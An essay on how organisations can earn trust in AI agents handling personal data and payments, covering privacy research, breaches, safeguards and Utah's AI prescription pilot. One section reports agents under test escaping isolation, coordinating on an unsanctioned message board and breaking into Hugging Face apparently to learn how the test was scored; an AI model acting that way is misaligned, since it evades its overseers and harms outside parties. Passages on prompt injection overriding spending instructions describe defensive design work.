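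The paradox doesn't explain this result very well, though, because it concerns a gap between what people say and what they do, and Wheeler and colleagues measured only what people said. Their respondents' stated worry had little to do with their stated wish to delegate. The gap is also less paradoxical than the name suggests. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2021 that a general attitude differs from a particular choice. A parent can value privacy highly and still give the airline a passport number, because the family can't fly otherwise.

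Resignation is a better explanation. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper reported in 2015 that 58% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had accepted that they had little. Someone in that position will say they are worried and delegate to an agent anyway, since refusing one agent won't get their data back. Wheeler and colleagues mention interviews in which chatbot users treated disclosure as "fair game" in exchange for a useful service. If resignation is common, a customer's willingness to connect a mailbox doesn't show that the customer trusts the company.

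I think the main explanations are the selection of AI users and the path through trust, and that resignation adds to both. I take the path through trust seriously mainly because of the experiments.

### Experiments that change what the agent can see

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an agent speak for each of 450 Americans in a group chat about either a work update or a family trip, with AI characters playing the colleagues or relatives. Each participant had first given the agent real personal information, including facts they did not want those colleagues or relatives to know.

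The researchers randomly varied whether an agent could see everything, everything except the items the participant had marked as private, or nothing. The table shows how ratings differed from those for an agent with full access.

| What the agent could see | Privacy concern | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except items marked private | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| Nothing about the participant | −2.07 | +0.97 | +0.97 |

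Withholding only the private items raised trust about nine-tenths as much as withholding everything. This is encouraging for people who build booking agents, because a booking agent needs some information about the family to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues also varied when the agent asked for approval: before every message, never, or only when a separate AI check found something potentially sensitive. Participants trusted the agent that asked selectively more than the one that always asked (by 0.49 points) and were less concerned about privacy. They also felt more in control, despite approving fewer messages, and were better at spotting leaks. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue, since a request is easier to take seriously when it appears only if something is at stake. Participants trusted the agent that never asked no less than the one that always asked, which is harder to explain.

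This experiment is the most direct evidence that protecting data raises trust in an agent, but it covers a narrow kind of protection. An agent with full access could reveal the participant's secret in the chat, so some people were probably reacting to an actual leak. The risk was also that a colleague or an aunt would learn the secret, not that a hacker would steal it or a company would sell it. Customers can't see encryption or a security audit working the way participants could see a leak in the chat, and the experiment gives little reason to think that announcing these measures would raise trust as much.

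Older experiments on shopping and surveys suggest that people respond to data protection when it is easy to see, though not always sensibly. In 2011 Janice Tsai and colleagues found that when privacy ratings appeared next to search results, online shoppers would pay roughly 60 cents more for a purchase of about $15 from a site with a better rating.

What people already have affects how much they value privacy. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) adapts a well-known experiment by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, in which shoppers received either an untraceable $10 gift card or a traceable $12 one and could swap it for the other. In the original experiment, about half of those who started with the untraceable card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the traceable card swapped it for the untraceable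 one. If people make choices about agents in the same way, many who would never switch off an agent's access to their mailbox might also never have switched it on.

Assuring people of confidentiality can backfire. The same 2026 paper adapts a second experiment, in which some people receive a plain invitation to a harmless survey and others also get a full page on how the researchers will keep their answers confidential. In the original experiment, published by Eleanor Singer and colleagues in 1992, the long assurance made people less willing to take part, presumably because it led them to expect sensitive questions.

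Reassurance about privacy, or a sense of control over it, can also make people less careful with their data. Athey and colleagues found that reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made students less likely to avoid surveillance. Laura Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein reported in 2013 that people disclosed more when they had more control over publishing their answers, even when strangers became more likely to see them.

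### What customers do after a breach

Data breaches mostly don't drive customers away, which suggests that data security isn't central to trust. Lillian Ablon and colleagues at the research institute RAND reported in 2016 that about a quarter of American adults remembered receiving notice of a breach in the previous year. Only 11% of people who had received such a notice stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with its response.

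Those figures depend on what people remember, but company records also show that customers react without necessarily leaving. In a 2018 study of a retailer that had lost customer data, Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika found that affected customers spent less and moved from the breached sales channel to the retailer's other channels, and that its best customers were the most forgiving. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found in 2015 that a breach at an American hospital had little immediate effect on patient numbers, but that repeated breaches over three years reduced them.

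The sensitivity of the data seems to matter too. Dana Turjeman and Fred Feinberg studied a breach at a dating site for people seeking affairs, where exposure could end a marriage. After the breach, users became less likely to search and send messages, and more likely to delete their photos.

Staying after a breach is poor evidence of trust, because changing banks may be a nuisance and changing hospitals may be impossible. People may also stay but share less. After a leak, the parent might keep the booking agent but disconnect the mailbox and type in the passport numbers by hand. A travel company that counted only customers would miss this loss of trust. None of these studies involved an AI agent, and a leak of a whole mailbox may feel more like the dating site's breach than the shop's.

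### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, an incident that fits neither the fear of hackers nor the fear of how companies themselves use data. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 of the agents, which should have been isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

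Someone deciding whether to give an agent a login also faces the risk that the agent will use its access in a way that neither its owner nor a thief intended. Kovetz keeps agents out of his email partly because of this risk and partly because somebody might take advantage of them. Stronger protection against prompt injection would not remove the risk that an agent misuses its access on its own.

It is hard to tell whether the break-in reduced trust. Later polls covered the speed of AI development, not handing data to agents. Hugging Face serves mainly developers, so most people had no account they could close in response. The clearest reaction came from the state of California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November).

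### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Some characters posed as therapists. In a test by consumer groups, described by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, one of these promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

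Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including users' private conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the objections that California's attorney general raised in a press release. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to registered minors. A buyer would also get users' account details, IP addresses and the risk scores that the company had given to people it flagged. The company had said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

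The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect the data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The only publicly named bidder was formed one day before the company picked it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

The objectors got part of what they wanted. Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still includes the chats of roughly 19 million American accounts, some of which may belong to children who gave a false age when they signed up.

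Users who trusted Character.AI had judged one company, and their conversations are now going to another that they never chose. No hacker was involved, and perfect encryption would not have prevented the transfer. The same could happen to a family whose travel company fails while its AI agent still holds their passport scans.

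## What can an organisation do to earn trust in its AI agents?

A deployer can earn trust in an AI agent by limiting the harm it can do, putting its mistakes right and publishing how often they happen. But researchers have tested few of the usual recommendations on agents that handle real money. Some measures, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI, may also reduce the deployer's sales.

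The table lists ten measures in roughly the order a travel company would take them for a booking agent. A field experiment uses real customers or operations, and expert judgement is informed reasoning that nobody has tested.

| Measure | Evidence that it affects trust or use | Evidence that it prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choose suitable tasks | Survey answers | Expert judgement |
| Limit access and data retention | Experiment, for access only | Experiment, on a benchmark |
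| Ask before costly or irreversible actions | Experiment, for selective requests | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Set spending limits | Expert judgement | Expert judgement |
| Provide undo and a stop | Survey answers | Expert judgement |
| Keep logs | Survey answers | Expert judgement |
| Disclose that AI is acting | Field experiment, in which sales fell | Expert judgement |
| Name who is liable | Survey answers | Expert judgement |
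| Offer redress | Experiment and field experiment | Expert judgement |
| Commission outside audits | Survey answers | Field experiment, in another industry |

### Choosing tasks and limiting access

The best tasks to start with are those that customers already want to hand over and where a mistake does little harm, such as comparing hotels. The OECD suggests that governments begin with public services where people already expect AI to help, which it sees as lower-risk, and build credibility there before moving into sensitive areas. The organisation also has to measure how well the agent does each task, because parents might gladly delegate visa questions to an agent that gets one answer in five wrong.

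The agent should get only the data each task needs. To find a free week, it needs to know when the family is busy but not why, and many calendars can share only the busy times. The parent can forward one airline email instead of opening the whole mailbox. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, several students were concerned that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a tuition deadline. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that narrow access is enough to reassure people.

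Narrow access also helps against prompt injection if the company divides the agent's work. One part can read hotel reviews without seeing private data, while another holds the passport numbers but communicates only with the chosen airline. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system based on a similar principle. One language model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second reads untrusted text but can't take actions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with guaranteed protection against certain attacks. An unprotected system completed 84%, but many travel companies could accept that difference.

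Data that the company has deleted can't leak, and nobody can buy it if the company goes bankrupt. A travel company could delete passport numbers once the family is home. It could also bind itself by contract to limit how it shares data. Nolla Health, a start-up whose AI prescribes acne treatments, has such a contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the start-up to sell, lease or otherwise transfer users' data to third parties, with exceptions such as filling a prescription or obeying a court order. Such a contract is firmer than a privacy policy, which a company can usually rewrite by itself.

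### Approval, spending limits and a way back

Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 students which safeguards they wanted. Fifteen chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. The researchers recommend separate permissions for each type of action, like those for phone apps. An agent might always ask before sending an email, ask once before creating files, and never ask before searching files. The team warns that people who face too many settings may allow or block everything, so most customers will depend on the defaults the company picks.

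A request to approve a payment should show the dates, the travellers' names, the total price and the refund terms, which the parent can judge better than the agent. The agent should make such requests rarely, both to avoid approval fatigue and because people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment trusted an agent more if it asked selectively.

A spending limit works best when the payment system enforces it. If "spend under $3,000" is only an instruction to the language model, a hidden message on a web page might override it, but a virtual card with a $3,000 limit will still decline any payment that exceeds it. The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, because a cap of $500 per payment would still allow ten payments of $490. No study seems to have tested whether such limits make people trust agents more. The main argument for them is that the user can't lose more than the card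 allows.

Whether a customer can undo an agent's action often depends on what the company has negotiated with its suppliers. In the United States, airlines must let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours, provided they book at least a week before departure. The rule doesn't apply to online travel agencies, so a travel company would have to make the same promise itself. A stop button also needs to cancel any scheduled payments, because they could still go through if it halted only the language model.

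### Proving who authorised a payment

When an agent tries to pay by card on a hotel's website, the hotel needs to know which agent it is, whom it acts for and whether that person agreed to the purchase. Public standards for this are still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agents on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In a NIST draft from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked organisations how they identify agents and control what each one may do.

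NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on topics including prompt injection and non-repudiation (ensuring that nobody can later deny having given an instruction). It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session on next steps. Deployers can therefore work through NIST's questions, but they have no finished standard to follow.

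Payment companies moved sooner. In September 2025, Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed records called mandates. A parent who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a refundable flight under $3,000. The seller and the bank can then check that the signature is genuine and that the purchase fits the conditions. Visa and Mastercard also announced their own systems in 2025, so a hotel may have to support several.

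A signed mandate helps settle who agreed to what, but it can't show that the agent chose well. If a planted review steers the agent to a bad hotel within the family's budget, the purchase still meets every condition the parent signed.

### Logs, disclosure and liability

A useful log records what the customer asked for, the limits they set, what the agent read, what it did and who approved it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest a running list of the files an agent touches, but they expect people to ignore a list that is too detailed. A company could give the parent five lines and keep the full record for investigators. The full record is a privacy risk, so it should show that the agent used a passport number but leave out the number itself.

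The law increasingly requires companies to disclose that people are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists state laws from 2024 and 2025 that require disclosure in regulated occupations and in consumer transactions. Under the 2025 law, an ordinary seller has to disclose the use of AI only when a customer clearly asks. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A booking agent may have to tell the hotel clerk it writes to, as well as the parent, that it is AI.

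Telling people that they are dealing with AI can reduce sales and trust. Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 on a field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient staff, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI lost trust, although those exposed by somebody else lost more. Customers are now more used to chatbots than they were in 2019, so the fall in sales might be smaller today. But if disclosure is voluntary, a company that discloses risks losing business to competitors that don't, which is a good reason to require disclosure by law.

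Companies also can't count on blaming the software. Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

Who pays is less clear when an agent buys the wrong thing with a card its user supplied. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but a bank could argue that a parent who gave the agent the card had authorised the purchase. The travel company can settle this beforehand by promising to refund any booking that differs from what the customer approved. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health similarly bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability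 for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

Redress also needs a person whom customers can reach, who has to answer by a deadline and has the authority to issue a refund. The evidence for redress is stronger than for most of these measures. In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, a chance to appeal made people more willing to accept AI in public services.

### The family holiday, action by action

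A company might apply these measures to the booking agent as follows. This design is based on expert judgement, and the company would have to test it.

| Action | Data the agent needs | Oversight | Remedy if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a free week | Busy and free times only | Parent confirms the dates once | Choose another week |
| Compare flights and hotels | Dates, budget, children's ages | Limits set in advance | Search again |
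| Check visa rules | Nationalities and destination | Parent checks the official site | Company pays costs caused by a wrong answer |
| Buy the flights | Names and a card limited to $3,000 | Parent approves names, dates, price and refund terms | Free cancellation for 24 hours; refund if the booking differs from what the parent approved |
| Send passport details | Passport numbers, deleted after the trip | Parent approves the recipient | Prompt warning of any leak and help replacing passports |
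| Email the grandparents | One address and the itinerary | Parent sees a preview | Send a correction |
| Rebook after a cancelled flight | Booking reference and a price limit | Parent approves if reachable; otherwise limits set in advance | A person on the phone; company pays any excess over the limit |

The user previews the email, even though a mistake in it would do little harm, because the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study strongly wanted a preview. Rebooking is the opposite case. A mistake could cost the family money, but requiring approval could leave them stuck in the airport overnight. A parent who is in the air when a connecting flight is cancelled can't approve a new one, and the last seats may be gone by the time they land.

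### Utah's staged approach to AI prescriptions

A deployer can give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, as in Nolla Health's pilot in Utah. Since 5 October 2026, adults with mild or moderate acne have been able to upload photographs of their face and get a first prescription without seeing a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

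Much of the system's safety comes from the limits on its task. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and can't prescribe oral medicines. If a patient is pregnant, under 18 or severely affected, it must block the case or pass it to a clinician, which the state calls a hard stop.

Accounts of the stages differ slightly. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, describes a second stage of about 500 further patients. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that *two* independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. To advance, a pilot must reach at least 95% agreement between physicians and AI, with no missed hard stops, over "hundreds of cases". The state's final stage is a monthly audit of at least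 10% of prescriptions instead of a weekly sample.

The state may be describing its general template, but the difference between a patient count and an agreement rate matters, because an agreement rate gives some evidence of performance and a patient count shows only that time has passed. The office says that a company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance, and the same rule should apply to any agent.

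The state also requires the pilot to return to full physician review after a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure, which must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record throughout. In the later stages, a doctor's name therefore goes on prescriptions the doctor has never seen, and the doctor could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little control over. Compulsory insurance and the ban on disclaiming liability should shift some of the responsibility back to the company.

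Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot does not settle whether the system is a medical device that needs federal permission, because a state can waive only its own rules.

### What results should allow the next step

A hundred patients is a small test. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The test reveals even less about hard stops, because they are rare. If only five of the 100 patients should trigger one, a system that misses 45% of such cases would still get all five right about one time in 20. Nolla could add invented patients, some pregnant or under 18, to see whether the system stops. Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and results for the hard stops among them would be more informative than the total.

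Agreement rates are also easy to inflate. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may go along with it. The Utah Office of AI Policy, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often human reviewers disagree with each other. If two doctors working separately choose different treatments for 10% of patients, a 4% disagreement with the AI may mean that the AI is very good, or that its answers influenced the doctors. Having doctors choose a treatment before they see the AI's would help distinguish between these explanations.

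The cases must also cover the whole job. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. If the first 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across the drugs, physicians would review about 1.3 per drug in real time.

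In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the board's letter. The rule for advancing has since become stricter, and each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it moves on.

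Before an organisation moves to checking only samples of an agent's work, it needs evidence about outcomes, such as side effects and complaints, because samples will miss many errors. If five of 1,000 prescriptions are harmful, a random 10% audit has a 59% chance of missing all five. So an agent should reach that stage only when its serious errors are very rare or easy to reverse. A travel company could apply the same tests separately to hotels, flights and visa advice, and might find that visa advice never gets past the first stage.

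### Apologies, refunds and restored control

Every agent will eventually make a mistake that a customer notices. Most research on repairing trust concerns people, robots or ordinary companies, so it applies only roughly to AI agents.

In the largest study, a coupon did more for customers' later spending than any wording of an apology. Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir reported in 2022 on a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. Some received one of several apologies, with or without a coupon for a future trip. Repeated apologies, and apologies that promised to do better, could be worse than no apology, probably because the next late ride broke the promise. The experiment measured spending, which isn't the same as trust, and a late ride is a less serious failure than a lost holiday.

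The kind of failure also affects how trust can be repaired. Peter Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a lapse of competence, while a denial worked better after an apparent lapse of integrity. The denials worked when evidence later cleared the accused, so the finding doesn't support denial by a company that is at fault. It does suggest that an apology will repair more trust when an agent books the wrong airport than when it shares a family's data without permission. Pochampally and colleagues argue that when an agent exceeds its authority, evidence of its reliability doesn't address the user's complaint, and the user needs a preview or a confirmation step next time.

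Attempts to repair trust work less well after repeated mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 240 people worked with a simulated robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness. Timing can also matter. In a 2015 simulation by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot's apology or promise worked when people next had to decide whether to follow it, but not straight after the error. A travel company might therefore explain what it has fixed when a customer starts to plan their next trip.

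Explaining why an agent might make mistakes can increase trust in it. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people who had seen an automated aid make errors trusted it more if they knew why it might err, even when it didn't deserve that trust. The evidence for giving people back control is less direct, because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey didn't test forecasts that people could adjust as a remedy after a particular failure. Giving a customer back the final say for a few bookings is inexpensive and protects them if the fault returns.

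### Reassurance without safety

Dzindolet's result raises a serious objection to this whole list. A company could adopt the measures that comfort people, skip those that reduce errors, and still see its survey scores rise. For example, an "approved by a human" label costs less than a reviewer with enough time, and customers can't tell which one the company has paid for.

Website seals are a discouraging precedent. Benjamin Edelman reported in 2011 that sites certified by TRUSTe, a privacy seal company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal was easy to get, and it was most useful to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. A stricter competing seal did somewhat better.

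Supporters of audits reply that outside checks and published failure rates tie trust to safety, because a company can then reassure people only by performing well. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this, provided the auditors are independent of the companies they check. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported false compliance. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on some plants, in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and knew their measurements might be rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. A travel company that hires its own auditor, and may drop it after a bad report, is closer to the old system.

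Published failure rates can also mislead. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery in the 1990s, and David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that hospitals and surgeons responded partly by avoiding sicker patients. A travel company could similarly make its agent's record look better by sending difficult bookings to staff. It should publish how many tasks the agent declined or passed on, along with the error rate for each type of task.

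The reply holds if somebody uses the results. Few parents will read an audit, and independent assurance was the least popular of the eight conditions in the Melbourne survey. But insurers, regulators and journalists do read audits, and they can make a bad one damaging to the organisation. Reassurance can also be honest. If an agent is reliable and people avoid it out of unfounded fear, a message that raises their trust brings that trust closer to what the agent deserves.

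### Measuring success

Error, override and complaint rates are each misleading on their own. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 bookings, of which 40 contain an error. Customers change 60 bookings, including 20 of the faulty ones. The override rate is 6%, higher than the 4% error rate, but half of the errors went through. In some of the other 40 cases, customers may have changed their minds. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because customers may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked.

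Complaints will miss the errors that customers don't notice, so the company can learn the true error rate only by checking bookings itself, including ones nobody questioned. If a random sample of 300 bookings contains no errors, the real rate is probably below 1%. The company should also count refunds and disconnected mailboxes, because some unhappy customers never complain.

An organisation can measure whether customers' trust is calibrated by asking them how likely its agent is to get a particular task right and comparing their answers with the agent's record.

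| Task | Customers' average estimate | Agent's record | Trust is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest fare | 85% | 97% | 12 points too low |
| Read the visa rules | 90% | 80% | 10 points too high |

Averaged over the two tasks, customers expect the agent to be right 87.5% of the time and it is right 88.5% of the time. These averages nearly match even though customers misjudge the agent's accuracy on both tasks. The company can also check whether customers correct visa answers more often than fares, as they should. If they don't, the company needs to warn them when they rely on a visa answer.

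Survey scores are still worth collecting if the company asks about specific tasks and keeps the wording the same from year to year. The company should welcome higher trust in the agent's handling of fares, but should want trust in its reading of visa rules to fall until that reading improves.
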